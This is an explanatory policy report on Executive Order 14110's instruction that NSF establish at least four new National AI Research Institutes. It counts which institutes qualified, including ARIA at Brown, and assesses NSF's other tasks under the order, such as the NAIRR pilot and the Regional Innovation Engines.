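# The Executive Order 14110 Directive to the National Science Foundation to Establish New AI Research Institutes

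## What the order required and what an institute is

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging set of instructions to US federal agencies on artificial intelligence (AI). One sentence in it, section 5.2(a)(iii) ("the directive"), gave the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF) 540 days to establish at least four new National AI Research Institutes. NSF funds most non-medical basic research at American universities. It and its partners were already funding 25 of these institutes through a program that was then three years old.

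A National AI Research Institute is a team of researchers at several universities, with partners in companies and government. The team competes for a single award, usually $16 to $20 million over four to five years, to fund a shared program of research and training.

### The program up to October 2023

The institutes date from Donald Trump's first term. In 2020 his administration announced the first seven, with $140 million over five years from NSF and other agencies. The White House release was titled *The Trump Administration Is Investing $1 Billion in Research Institutes*, but most of the billion was for five Department of Energy quantum research centers. Up to $625 million went to those centers, and companies and universities promised them another $300 million. The AI institutes were to work on subjects such as machine learning, precision agriculture and forecasting. NSF expected more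 awards by the following summer, and in 2021 it and its partners added 11 institutes.

In May 2023, NSF announced the third round, seven institutes for $140 million, which brought total investment in the network close to half a billion dollars. Two of the institutes were for education, and the other five covered trustworthy AI, cybersecurity, climate-smart farming and forestry, the links between AI and neuroscience, and decision-making in emergencies and public health. NSF had already announced one of the seven, a University at Buffalo institute on speech and language services for children, in January. Five other federal bodies and IBM shared the cost of the round with NSF, and the Department of Agriculture paid for the farming and forestry institute by itself.

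The 25 institutes cited in Biden's order came in groups of seven, eleven and seven. The National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across agencies, gives the same total in its annual status report, *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024). The report lists two lead agencies, NSF and the Department of Agriculture's research funder. It puts federal spending on the institutes at $118.5 million in 2023 and $69 million in 2024, with $72.3 million projected for 2025.

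Congress gave the program a basis in law only after the first awards, through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect on January 1, 2021. Section 5201 of the act, now in the U.S. Code under the title *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*, requires an institute to be a partnership of public and private organizations. An institute must support research across several disciplines and universities, offer education from undergraduate to professional level, and help train an AI workforce. It must also have the potential to turn its research into applications and products.

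Under the statute, an institute can focus on one economic or social sector, such as health, agriculture or energy, but it must then include a component on the "ethical, societal, safety, and security implications" of using AI in that sector. An institute can instead work on a challenge common to many AI systems, such as trustworthiness, or on foundational science. Congress did not require the ethics and safety component for this second group, so under the statute as worded, an institute for the mathematics of machine learning would not have to study safety. The National Science and Technology Council summarized the provision more loosely, as though the requirement applied to every institute.

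By law, the first award to an institute runs for five years, after which the institute may apply for five more, so founding an institute is legally separate from renewing one. Any agency that funds an institute must choose it through a peer-reviewed competition and check that its focus does not needlessly duplicate another institute's.

### TRAILS as an example

Of the seven institutes announced in May 2023, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) came closest to the concerns of Biden's order. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Maryland leads the institute under the computer scientist Hal Daumé III. George Washington University and Morgan State University provide more faculty members, and Cornell University provides a specialist in human judgment. Partners outside the universities included the auditing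 and moderation firms Arthur AI and Checkstep, the research group FinRegLab, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, which also pays part of the institute's $20 million in funding.

The research has four strands, each with its own leader:

- bringing the people whom an AI system affects into its design;
- building machine-learning algorithms that reflect those people's values;
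- measuring how people make sense of AI systems, and whether their trust fits how reliable the systems are;
- studying how governments and organizations can govern AI with public participation.

Daumé says people "overtrust" some systems with tasks the systems cannot do and "undertrust" other systems that would help them. NIST staff work with the institute on benchmarks, test beds and certification methods for properties such as safety, fairness and privacy.

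The government funds such an award in installments. According to HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, a commercial copy of the federal award record, the TRAILS agreement runs from June 1, 2023 to May 31, 2028. The government committed $2.25 million at the outset and had committed a total of $17.2 million by September 2025. An institute therefore depends on NSF's budget for years after its founding.

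TRAILS passes on part of its money as seed grants. In August 2026, in its fourth round, it gave just over $515,000 to five teams at its four universities, in grants of $40,000 to $160,000. The projects included safer autonomous drones and a study of how local governments in Maryland and Washington, D.C. put AI principles into practice. Another team is developing a four-course certificate in responsible AI for public health. A blog post, *Interdisciplinary AI summer undergrad research opportunity* (2026), advertised a ten-week undergraduate research fellowship at Maryland in the summer of 2026 with a stipend of $8,000. For community education, George Washington University's *TRAILS Announces Broader Impact Awards to Empower Trustworthy AI Leaders* (2026) reports 11 awards of up to $25,000 each.

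### The wording of the directive

The Federal Register published the official text of the order as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The directive specifies what the National Science Foundation must do, the deadline, the number of new institutes, and the baseline for counting them.

Biden directed NSF to "establish" the institutes but did not define the word. He used other verbs for NSF's two neighboring tasks, which were to "launch" a pilot of a national AI computing resource and to "fund and launch" a regional innovation partnership. The 2020 Act offers some guidance, because in it Congress treats the "planning, establishment, and support" of institutes as separate things that an agency can pay for. On that usage, an award that creates an institute would establish it, but a call for proposals or a planning grant would not. It remains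 unclear whether an institute is established when it is announced, when the agreement is signed, or on the first day of funded work. TRAILS was announced on May 4, 2023 and started on June 1, a difference of weeks that could matter close to a deadline. The directive does not require an institute to have produced any research by the deadline.

"At least four" is a minimum. NSF could establish six and comply.

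Because the order called for new institutes, a renewal award, which funds a further phase of an existing institute, would not have counted toward the four. This mattered because the five-year awards made in 2020 were due to end in 2025, the year of the deadline, and NSF would soon have to decide which of its oldest institutes to keep.

The last condition is that the new institutes be "in addition to the 25 currently funded" on the date of the order, October 30, 2023, so the seven institutes of May 2023 do not count. Biden asked for four additions, not a total of 29, so NSF would not have had to replace an older institute that closed before the deadline. Institutes that NSF was already planning but had not yet funded do count. NSF had a competition under way when Biden signed, so it could meet the directive in full without doing anything it would not have done anyway.

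The deadline for establishing the institutes was April 22, 2025, 540 days after October 30, 2023. NSF had only 90 days for the computing pilot and 150 for the regional partnership.

Section 5.2(a) opens with a statement of purpose that covers both the directive and those two tasks. They are meant to strengthen public-private partnerships that advance AI, bring it to market and find ways to reduce its risks. They are also meant to encourage AI systems that are trustworthy, safe and fair and that protect people's privacy. So the institutes were meant to serve both industry and safety, although the section is headed "Promoting Innovation" and the order had a separate section on safety and security.

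This purpose does little to limit the choice of institutes, because Biden named no topic for them. An institute on crop breeding would satisfy the directive as fully as one on the control of advanced AI, provided it met the conditions of the 2020 Act. Biden was more specific about the regional partnership in the same section, where he required it to give priority to AI-related work and offered examples. The directive itself does not require the four institutes to work on AI safety; that reading relies on the preamble.

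The order also provided no money. If each cost as much as TRAILS, four institutes would cost about $80 million over five years, or $16 million a year. The annual amount is a little under a quarter of what federal agencies spent on the whole network in 2024, which is modest for NSF but significant for this program.

### What an executive order can make NSF do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a legal introduction for Congress, explains that the Constitution does not mention such orders and that no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. They are accepted because presidents have long issued them, beginning with George Washington. An order has the force of law only if the president draws on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the office. In the 2020 Act, Congress had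 already told NSF's director to run the institutes program, so Biden's order added only how many new institutes to establish and by what date.

The president could direct NSF even though it calls itself an independent agency. The exemption in Biden's order covers independent *regulatory* agencies, and NSF regulates no industry. Its director is a political appointee, and the directive addressed that director by title. An order can move an item up an agency's list of priorities and give staff a date to work toward, and the White House can ask about progress.

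Nobody outside the government could have enforced the directive, however. Section 13 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, includes the usual disclaimer that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a university that lost the competition or an advocacy group that wanted a fifth institute could not have sued NSF for missing the deadline. An executive order can also fail to achieve its aim. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) cites Barack Obama's January 2009 order on closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, which was still open fifteen years later. It also traces a rule on notices to workers about union membership through four presidents, from George H. W. Bush to Obama, with each successor reversing the president before him. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which required only his signature.

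Funding is a harder limit, because only Congress can appropriate federal money and an executive order cannot spend more than Congress has approved. Section 13 makes the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the 2020 Act has a similar condition. NSF therefore had to fund the four institutes from whatever budget Congress passed for fiscal years 2024 and 2025 (the federal fiscal year begins on October 1), or persuade other agencies, companies and foundations to share the cost, as it had in earlier rounds.

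The other limit is merit review, NSF's procedure for choosing among proposals. According to NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions*, a program officer checks that a proposal is complete and follows the rules, then usually sends it to outside experts. They judge it on intellectual merit, "broader impacts" (its likely benefit to society), and any extra criteria in the solicitation, NSF's published call for proposals. The program officer weighs their advice and makes a recommendation. Zhang (2025), in *Trump Gives Political Appointees Final Say on Grants*, reports that a division director generally made the final decision, and that both the director and the program officer are career civil servants. Those arrangements held while the directive was in force. In August 2025 Trump ordered that political appointees approve new grants, and in December NSF lowered the usual minimum of outside reviews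 from three to two, as McKenzie (2026) reported in *FYI science policy briefs*.

Biden could not have skipped peer review, because Congress had required it for the institutes by statute, and an executive order cannot override a statute. He could tell NSF how many institutes to establish, but not which proposals to select. If reviewers had found only three proposals worth funding, NSF would have had to either fund a weak fourth institute or miss the order's target.

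Merit review also takes time. TRAILS won its award under NSF solicitation 22-502, whose number makes it one of the first of fiscal year 2022, which began in October 2021. TRAILS started work in June 2023, about twenty months later. At that pace, a competition opened on the day Biden signed the order would have produced its first institutes in the summer of 2025, after the deadline, so the four institutes would almost certainly have to come from the competition already running.

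## The competition and the institutes that count toward the four

When Biden signed the order, NSF was already running a competition under solicitation NSF 23-610, which it had posted on August 1, 2023 (NSF, 2023). It offered $100 million for an estimated five institutes on three themes. NSF planned to fund up to two institutes on AI for astronomy in fiscal year 2024. In fiscal year 2025, it planned to fund one on AI for discovering new materials and two or more on "Strengthening AI", which meant making AI systems more reliable. The awards were to be the program's usual size and depended on the availability of funds.

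### How NSF chose the winners

Only colleges, universities and nonprofit research organizations in the United States could lead a bid. Each could submit at most two preliminary proposals, so large universities first had to choose among their own teams. The University of Southern California set its internal deadline for September 15, 2023, more than six weeks before the order was issued.

To enter the competition, a team first had to submit a six-page preliminary proposal describing its research and its members. NSF then advised the team to continue or to stop, but the team could ignore the advice. Preliminary proposals were due on October 31, 2023, the day after Biden signed the order, for astronomy teams and on January 12, 2024, for the other teams.

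Full proposals followed in February and May 2024, with 25 pages of plans, annual budgets for five years and a statement on ethics training. Outside experts judged them on NSF's two standard criteria and three additional ones: whether the institute would advance AI itself, whether work on a practical problem would drive that advance, and whether the institute would have a lasting effect through training and partnerships. A team that proposed only to apply existing AI methods to telescope images would have done badly.

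NSF could then invite finalists to a "reverse site visit", in which the team answers reviewers' questions by video instead of hosting them on campus. It scheduled these visits for May and June 2024 in astronomy and for late November and December 2024 in the other two themes. NSF expected to announce the astronomy winners in August 2024 and the rest in April 2025, the month of the directive's deadline. Work at the later institutes was to begin on June 1, 2025, after the deadline.

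### What the outside funders paid for and could influence

The Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and basic science, agreed to match NSF's money for astronomy, with each contributing up to $20 million. An astronomy institute therefore has two awards of up to $10 million, one from each funder, with separate budgets and rules. According to the Simons Foundation's *NSF-Simons National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes in the Astronomical Sciences*, the foundation's award could pay for expenses including salaries, tuition, travel, conferences and computing equipment. Foundation staff could watch the review panels and were to agree on the winners with NSF staff. The foundation then reviewed the chosen proposals under its own policies.

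Companies had less influence. The chipmaker Intel helped fund the materials theme, and the bank Capital One helped fund one award in Strengthening AI. Both donated to NSF without restrictions, and neither could take part in the reviews or join a bid in the theme it was funding. After the reviews, NSF could show a company the finalists' proposals in its theme, with the reviewers' names removed, and hear its opinion, but NSF made the final decision.

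A company that contributes to an award receives a free, non-exclusive license to use whatever the institute invents or writes with that award in the company's own products and services. Teams in Strengthening AI could tell NSF in advance that they would refuse money from a particular partner. The Defense Department and NIST were also partners, but they had not promised to contribute. They could observe the reviews before deciding.

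### The three goals of "Strengthening AI"

NSF's reason for this theme was that companies were putting large AI models into wide use although the models were not always reliable and could not always justify their output in terms that users understood. It wanted systems that combined the high performance of specialized AI with the adaptability of a human-like general intelligence, which it called "strong AI" and said nobody had yet built. Every proposal had to address three goals:

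- **Grounding.** A system must understand the concepts it works with and connect its output to them. NSF expected such a system to recognize its own limits, adapt quickly to new subjects and resist manipulation.
- **Instructibility.** A system must change its behavior appropriately when people give it explicit feedback, even if they are not experts. Researchers must show this by experiment.
- **Alignment.** Researchers must judge a system by how well its operation fits the objective truth in its field, the expectations of society and the intentions of people. Proposals needed "rigorous plans to evaluate this capability".

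NSF warned that bids neglecting any of the three were unlikely to win. It also discouraged teams from relying mainly on bigger models and more data, unless they could give compelling reasons to expect a breakthrough.

This broad sense of alignment covers both a chatbot that gets a fact wrong and a system that works against its users' wishes. NSF did not single out the control of systems more capable than people. Even so, the theme, which NSF had chosen three months before Biden's order, was much closer to the order's safety aims than the directive itself was, since the directive named no topic.

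### CosmicAI and SkAI

NSF and the Simons Foundation announced the two astronomy institutes on September 18, 2024, according to NOIRLab (2024), the national astronomy laboratory that helps lead one of them. Each institute receives $20 million over five years, half from each funder. NSF counted 27 institutes in the program, including these two.

The University of Texas at Austin leads the NSF-Simons AI Institute for Cosmic Origins (CosmicAI). Its researchers want to speed up the analysis of telescope data and the simulation of processes such as the chemistry inside stars, and they are building an AI assistant that answers astronomers' questions. HigherGov's *NSF-SIMONS AI Institute for Cosmic Origins* lists the federal award as number 2421782. The award began on October 1, 2024, the date NSF had scheduled before the order, and by September 2025 the government had committed $4.5 million of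 its $10 million share.

Northwestern University leads the NSF-Simons AI Institute for the Sky (SkAI), with the University of Chicago, two campuses of the University of Illinois and the Adler Planetarium. Its subjects include neutron stars, black holes, galaxy formation and the role of dark matter and dark energy.

Both institutes promise trustworthy AI. The Oden Institute's *NSF-Simons AI Institute for Cosmic Origins* lists trustworthiness, interpretability, efficiency and robustness as CosmicAI's four research themes. In astronomy, trustworthiness and interpretability mostly mean that a tool gives correct answers and that scientists can see how it reached them. CosmicAI, for example, plans to develop explainable methods and use them to study dark matter. Both institutes hope such methods will be useful in other fields, and they could be, but neither institute set out to study how AI can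 harm people.

### The AI-Materials Institute

On July 29, 2025, NSF, with Capital One and Intel, announced $100 million for five institutes and a coordinating hub. Two of the five institutes were new. This funding is separate from the $100 million in the 2023 solicitation.

One was the NSF AI-Materials Institute (AI-MI) at Cornell University, a $20 million project. It was expected to open that fall, according to Princeton University's *Princeton tapped as partner for new NSF-funded AI Materials institute* (2025). Its researchers are to build an online portal that combines a language model with measurements, simulations, images and scientific papers. Scientists could ask it questions in ordinary English and get answers traceable to data. The abstract of award 2433348, as copied by the grant-search site FindGrants, mentions materials for quantum computing, new superconductors, and peptides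 (short chains of amino acids) that remove microplastics. The team hopes to shorten a discovery cycle from months to days, partly by using laboratories that run experiments automatically.

Like the astronomy institutes, AI-MI needs tools that its own scientists can check. That is its main connection with trustworthiness.

### ARIA

The other new institute has much more to do with safety. The AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants (ARIA), at Brown University, has $20 million over five years to study assistants that could support people's mental and behavioral health. HigherGov's *AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants (ARIA)* lists award number 2433429, a start date of October 1, 2025, and an initial commitment of $4 million. The record links the award to NSF 23-610, and the institute's three research areas are grounding, instructability (ARIA's spelling) and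 alignment, so ARIA clearly came from the Strengthening AI theme.

The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick leads the institute. In Brown University's announcement (2025), she calls mental health a setting "that embodies all the hardest problems facing AI today". An AI assistant for a person in distress has to understand that person, predict the effect of its replies and make its reasoning transparent. The need is also immediate, because people already take personal problems to ChatGPT and other chatbots, and companies are selling apps for this purpose.

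In their work on grounding, ARIA's researchers plan to develop models that learn efficiently and represent cause and effect, along with tests of progress toward trustworthy assistants. Their work on instructability includes theories of how people interact with AI and new methods for describing what happens inside a model. For alignment, the team wants to first define precisely what it means for an assistant to be aligned, then turn that definition into experiments and develop measures that hold up in complicated ethical and social situations.

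In the shorter term, Pavlick hopes to develop safeguards against replies that reinforce a user's delusions or worsen distress. Her team will also ask which systems nobody should build. One possibility is an assistant that reads smartwatch data and nudges the wearer toward a goal, which raises questions about privacy, accuracy and when a therapist should be involved.

These questions explain the mix of partners, which includes Dartmouth's center for technology and behavioral health, the civil society group Data and Society, and universities such as Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. According to the University of New Mexico's *UNM joins Brown University in national institute* (2025), a computer scientist and a law professor lead that university's part, in which a team will build and evaluate AI systems. Google and the National Institutes of Health are among the collaborators.

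Capital One is contributing $1 million over five years, or 5% of the total. Under the solicitation, that is enough to give the bank a license to ARIA's inventions unless it declines one.

ARIA is the only one of the four new institutes with safety at the center of its work, though it focuses on one kind of safety, that of vulnerable people talking with an AI assistant. Pavlick argues that the problems are general but acute in mental health, and a sound way of measuring alignment would be useful well beyond therapy. It is not yet clear whether ARIA can produce one. The institute held its launch event only in November 2025 (Brown University, 2025), and its award runs until September 2030.

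### The renewals and the hub

The other three institutes in the July 2025 announcement dated from 2020 and received money for a further phase:

- The Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML), at the University of Texas at Austin, works on the mathematics behind generative AI.
- The Institute for Student AI-Teaming (iSAT), at the University of Colorado Boulder, builds AI partners that help groups of schoolchildren learn together. More than 6,000 middle-school students and educators have benefited from its tools and lessons.
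- The Molecule Maker Lab Institute (MMLI), at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, uses AI to design and make molecules such as drugs and catalysts.

IFML's renewal is worth $20 million, according to the Austin Journal's *NSF renews $20M grant for UT Austin’s artificial intelligence institute*. One of the institute's four lines of research is the robustness and safety of generative models, particularly how they behave on data unlike their training data. Some of the safety research in the 2025 round was therefore at an institute that cannot count toward the directive.

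The renewals seem to have come through a separate process. HigherGov's *Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning* lists no solicitation for award 2505865, whereas the records for ARIA and CosmicAI both cite NSF 23-610. *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026), a blog post by the grant-writing software company Granted, explains that the original calls did not promise renewal and that NSF later offered it as a competitive, peer-reviewed option. No similar record confirms this for iSAT and MMLI, but both came from the same 2020 group as IFML, and the same announcement covered new funding for all three.

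The hub is the AI Institutes Virtual Organization (AIVO), led by the University of California, Davis. It began as a pilot in 2022. It organizes meetings, helps the institutes work together and publicizes their research, but is not a research institute itself.

### Counting to four

| Award | Lead university | Announced | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosmicAI | Texas at Austin | September 2024 | New institute |
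| SkAI | Northwestern | September 2024 | New institute |
| AI-MI | Cornell | July 2025 | New institute |
| ARIA | Brown | July 2025 | New institute |
| IFML | Texas at Austin | July 2025 | Renewal |
| iSAT | Colorado Boulder | July 2025 | Renewal |
| MMLI | Illinois Urbana-Champaign | July 2025 | Renewal |
| AIVO | California, Davis | July 2025 | Coordinating hub |

The 25 institutes named in the order, plus two in 2024 and two in 2025, make 29. NSF AIVO (2025) gives the same totals of 25, 27 and 29, and lists the two new institutes separately from the three continuing ones. NSF created the minimum number Biden had asked for, but it announced the last two 98 days after the deadline of April 22, 2025, and ARIA's award started 162 days after it. The deadline no longer applied by then, because Trump had revoked the order in January 2025.

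If only institutes established by the deadline count, the total is two. The White House gave the same figure in a fact sheet of October 30, 2024, which listed the astronomy institutes among the order's achievements. It also said that agencies had completed on time every action due in the order's first year. Those actions did not include the directive, whose deadline was almost six months away.

The renewals among the five institutes of July 2025 do not count toward the four, so adding all five to the two of 2024 gives a wrong total of seven. The mistake is easy to make from coverage such as *NSF invests $100 million in new U.S. AI research institutes* (Buntz, 2025), whose headline suggests that all five were new. The University of Texas article *UT to Lead the Next Gen of AI* (Davidson, 2025) makes the opposite error by describing IFML as one of five institutes to receive renewed investment.

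Official totals also need care. In November 2024, two months after the astronomy announcement, the National Science and Technology Council still gave the number of institutes as 25. The 29 institutes counted in 2025 included at least one that was winding down. FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding* reports that NSF had declined to renew AI2ES, an institute for trustworthy AI in weather and ocean science at the University of Oklahoma. AI2ES had a year left to spend its original grant, and its closure would not change the count toward the four.

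Neither NSF nor the White House appears to have declared the directive fulfilled. The total of four is inferred from NSF's announcements and the award records.

### Whether the order added anything

NSF would probably have created these institutes without the order. It had chosen the themes, found the partners and set the timetable before Biden signed, and all four institutes fit that plan. It had also been issuing solicitations regularly, including 20-503 (NSF, 2019), 20-604 (NSF, 2020) and 22-502, so the order isn't needed to explain a new competition in 2023.

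Whoever drafted the directive seems to have known NSF's plan. Biden asked for at least four institutes when NSF expected five, and his deadline fell in the month when NSF expected to announce the last of them. No document shows that this was deliberate, but a White House that wanted a promise the agency could keep would set a target slightly below the existing plan and a deadline that matched it.

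Perhaps the best evidence on whether the directive was necessary is that NSF announced AI-MI and ARIA six months after Trump revoked the order, when it no longer bound the agency. The directive was plainly not necessary for NSF to announce those two institutes, though it may have helped earlier, while NSF was reviewing their proposals.

The order arguably gave the competition some protection. A solicitation does not bind NSF to make any awards, and Congress had not yet settled the budgets that would fund them. An agency short of funds can postpone a new institute more easily than it can stop funding an existing one. The presidential target gave NSF's leaders a reason to go ahead with the competition.

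The evidence that the order sped anything up is weaker. NSF announced the astronomy institutes about a month later than planned, and CosmicAI started on the scheduled day. The other two came about three months late, after the order was revoked. This pattern is consistent with the order having kept NSF to its timetable, but the change of administration alone could have caused the delay. A private foundation was also paying half the cost of the astronomy institutes, which made them easier to protect.

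NSF had expected to make at least two awards in Strengthening AI, the theme most closely related to AI safety, but made only one, to ARIA. It gave no reason in its announcement. Even if the order had remained in force, it would not have required NSF to fund the missing fifth institute, because four were enough to comply.

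## The other research tasks the order gave NSF

Biden gave NSF up to 270 days for its other research tasks, half the time he allowed for the new institutes, so all of their deadlines passed while the order was in force. NSF led four of the six main tasks and assisted with the other two.

| Task | Clause | Deadline | In charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot of a national AI computing resource | 5.2(a)(i) | January 28, 2024 | NSF |
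| Regional Engine that prioritizes AI | 5.2(a)(ii) | March 28, 2024 | NSF |
| Privacy research network | 9(c)(i) | February 27, 2024 | NSF, with the Energy Department |
| AI education and workforce funding | 6(c) | None | NSF |
| Training of 500 researchers | 5.2(b) | February 27, 2024 | Energy Department, with NSF |
| AI testbeds | 4.1(a)(ii)(B) | July 26, 2024 | Commerce Department, with NSF and the Energy Department |

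The White House reported progress on the order in a series of fact sheets. Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) kept a public tracker in which they compared those claims with other evidence.

### The NAIRR pilot

Many university researchers lack the computing power and other tools to study advanced AI. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives them shared access to computers, data, models and training. Biden told NSF to launch a pilot version within 90 days, and he gave other agencies 45 days to report what they could contribute.

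NSF launched the pilot on January 24, 2024, four days before the deadline. Ten other federal agencies and 25 partners outside government took part, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), which counted the task as done because the pilot had its own website and several partners had announced that they were taking part. In May, NSF and the Energy Department chose the first 35 projects to receive computing time, 27 on machines that NSF funds and eight on the Energy Department's. The White House reported that by October 2024 the pilot had supported more than 150 research teams in 34 states, whose projects included work on deepfake detection, AI safety and medical diagnosis.

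The pilot kept growing after Trump revoked the order, and NSF put the number of teams at more than 600 by the end of 2025. That September, NSF published a call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), to find an organization to run a lasting version. Proposals were due by February 4, 2026.

The San Diego Supercomputer Center won the competition, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) announced on September 1, 2026, that NSF is paying $35 million over five years for the new NAIRR Operations Center. It also reports that the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states, in its first two and a half years. NSF's figure of more than 800 is for research projects, so the two totals need not conflict.

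The center will run a single national portal, train and help users, and move suitable parts of the pilot into the long-term system. Its award averages $7 million a year and pays for coordination. The computers come from federal agencies, universities and companies, so how much computing time researchers get will still depend on what those partners provide. The center will also work with NSF's new State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which are meant to widen access to computing through local partnerships.

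### Counting the Engines

An NSF Regional Innovation Engine is a regional partnership that NSF funds to turn research into local industry and jobs. Biden gave NSF 150 days to "fund and launch at least one" Engine that "prioritizes AI-related work". His examples of such work were AI-related research, societal needs and workforce needs.

On January 29, 2024, 91 days after Biden signed the order, NSF announced its first ten Engines, with teams in 18 states. NSF needs much longer than three months to run a competition of this size, so it had almost certainly begun choosing the Engines before the order, as it had with the institutes.

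Whether any of the ten Engines prioritized AI is less clear. The White House offered the Piedmont Triad Regenerative Medicine Engine as its example that day. NSF had committed $15 million to it over two years, with up to $160 million possible over a decade. The Engine aims to create new clinical therapies and produce them at scale, "including by leveraging AI". AI is one of its tools, and the White House did not claim it was the main one.

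Researchers at Stanford HAI also marked the task as implemented, two months ahead of the deadline, but they relied on a different Engine. They wrote in their tracker that the Central Florida Semiconductor Innovation Engine "can be considered related to AI". They did not explain the connection. It is presumably that AI systems run on advanced chips, but that reasoning would also make much of the electronics industry related to AI.

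In October 2024 the White House said that seven of the ten Engines "include a focus on advancing AI", but it did not name the seven.

NSF had added no Engines in the meantime. The number rose because the White House was now counting every Engine with some focus on AI, which is a looser condition than the order's. An Engine can use AI, supply the AI industry or include an AI project without prioritizing AI over its other work. Neither of the two named examples clearly qualifies under a strict reading of "prioritizes". NSF probably complied if one Engine with a substantial program of AI research or job training is enough. Biden did not say how much AI work an Engine needed, so almost any count from zero to seven is defensible. The institutes are easier to count because each new one has its own award.

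In 2025, NSF named 15 finalists for a second round of Engines and mentioned energy-grid security, quantum computing and critical mineral extraction as subjects. It said that an initial $135 million for the program had attracted more than $1 billion in matching commitments, and that the technologies to benefit would include AI, chipmaking, energy storage and disaster preparedness.

### Privacy research

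Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) let people use data while limiting what they can learn about individuals. Federated learning, for example, lets several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patients' records. Differential privacy allows a statistics office to publish facts about a group while mathematically limiting what those facts reveal about any one member.

Biden gave NSF 120 days to work with the Energy Department to fund a Research Coordination Network on privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs). Such a network lets researchers with existing projects share information, plan joint work and develop standards. The order also told NSF to ask other agencies, within 240 days, where they could use PETs, and to draw on the results of a PETs prize competition held by the United States and Britain.

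In its October 2024 fact sheet, the White House reported that NSF and the Energy Department had established the network. It did not give a starting date, but said generally that agencies had completed every action on schedule. NSF had also launched a $23 million program called Privacy-preserving Data Sharing in Practice, to develop PETs for particular uses and build places to test them. The program was not part of the 120-day task, but it fits the order's separate request that NSF favor research to help agencies adopt PETs.

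The $23 million is slightly more than the usual cost of one AI institute. The White House mentioned a $68 million Energy Department effort in the same paragraph, but that money was for AI in science generally, and only some of the projects concerned privacy. Adding the two sums would greatly overstate the spending on PETs.

### Education and workforce funding

In Section 6(c), Biden told NSF to "prioritize available resources" for AI education and workforce development, using existing programs, fellowships and awards. The section dealt with how NSF divided money it already had, and it set no deadline or target.

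NSF responded on December 1, 2023 by announcing the EducateAI initiative in a "Dear Colleague Letter", a notice to researchers and educators about the kinds of proposals it wants. The letter covered AI education from preschool to the undergraduate level. In January 2024, the White House presented EducateAI as helping to fulfill section 6(c). Stanford HAI marked the task "in progress", since setting priorities is an ongoing duty.

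In October 2024 the White House said that NSF had invested "millions of dollars" in programs to train future AI leaders, including EducateAI. It did not give a separate amount for EducateAI or the number of students or teachers involved. These statements therefore don't show whether the order led NSF to move any money toward AI education, or how much.

NSF has continued to fund this kind of work under Trump. In 2025 it expanded AI education in schools and paid for graduate traineeships in AI. It has since announced the first awards under the CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service, which it says supports training in AI and cybersecurity. These programs serve much the same purpose as section 6(c), but they are not evidence that EducateAI itself continued.

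### Testbeds and the 500 researchers

Biden defined a testbed as a facility or mechanism for rigorous and repeatable testing of a technology. He gave the Commerce Department 270 days to make testbeds available for safe and trustworthy AI and for PETs. The department was to work through NIST and coordinate with NSF and the Energy Department.

Stanford HAI listed this task as "in progress" in June 2024, a month before the deadline. Its evidence was mostly about the same clause's guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system fail or misbehave. NSF's clearest contribution to testbeds was the $23 million privacy program, since the clause covers testing PETs as well as AI.

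Biden ordered the Energy Department's own testbeds separately, in section 4.1(b), which gave NSF no named role. By October 2024 the department had expanded them and used them to test whether AI models posed a risk to nuclear security. The department also runs the AI Testbed at Argonne National Laboratory, where scientists test the performance of new kinds of AI chips rather than the dangers of AI models. It opened that facility to more researchers on the day the NAIRR pilot began.

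In section 5.2(b), Biden gave the Energy Department 120 days to set up a pilot program, in coordination with NSF, to improve existing training for scientists, with a goal of 500 new researchers by 2025. On February 27, 2024, the last day allowed, the department opened a web portal listing education and training opportunities at both agencies. (Stanford's tracker gives the deadline as 150 days, but the order says 120.) Stanford's researchers counted the task as "implemented" because of the programs on the portal.

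That was generous, because a list of opportunities shows that training existed, but not that the department had improved it or that 500 more people would receive it. In October 2024 the White House still described training 500 researchers by 2025 as a goal. It said the department was using its national laboratories to train them, but didn't say how many had finished.

### How Stanford checked the government's claims

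The tracker was a joint project of Stanford HAI and two other Stanford groups, the RegLab and the Center for Research on Foundation Models. They divided the order into 150 requirements and recorded for each one who was responsible, when it was due and what the White House and the agency had said about it. Then they looked for public evidence, such as official documents and news reports, and gave the requirement one of three labels:

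- **Implemented** meant that there was enough public evidence of full completion apart from the White House's own fact sheet.
- **In progress** meant that an agency had done only part of the work, that the extent of its progress was unclear, or that the duty was a continuing one.
- **Not verifiably implemented** meant that the researchers had found no conclusive evidence of full completion.

Ninety days after the order, the White House said that agencies had completed everything due by then, which was 21 requirements in Stanford's tracker. Stanford's researchers could confirm 11 (52%), found eight more in progress, and could not verify the other two. At 180 days, they confirmed 49 (71%) of the 69 requirements that were due and that the White House claimed as complete, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*.

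The 90-day result depends on whether work in progress counts. In their February 2024 article, the researchers emphasized that they had confirmed full or partial progress on 19 of the 21 requirements, a "90 percent success rate". On their later summary page, they emphasized the 11 requirements they had confirmed as complete. Both figures come from the same assessment. The lower figure is the right one for testing a claim that agencies had finished, but it does not show that they neglected the other ten requirements.

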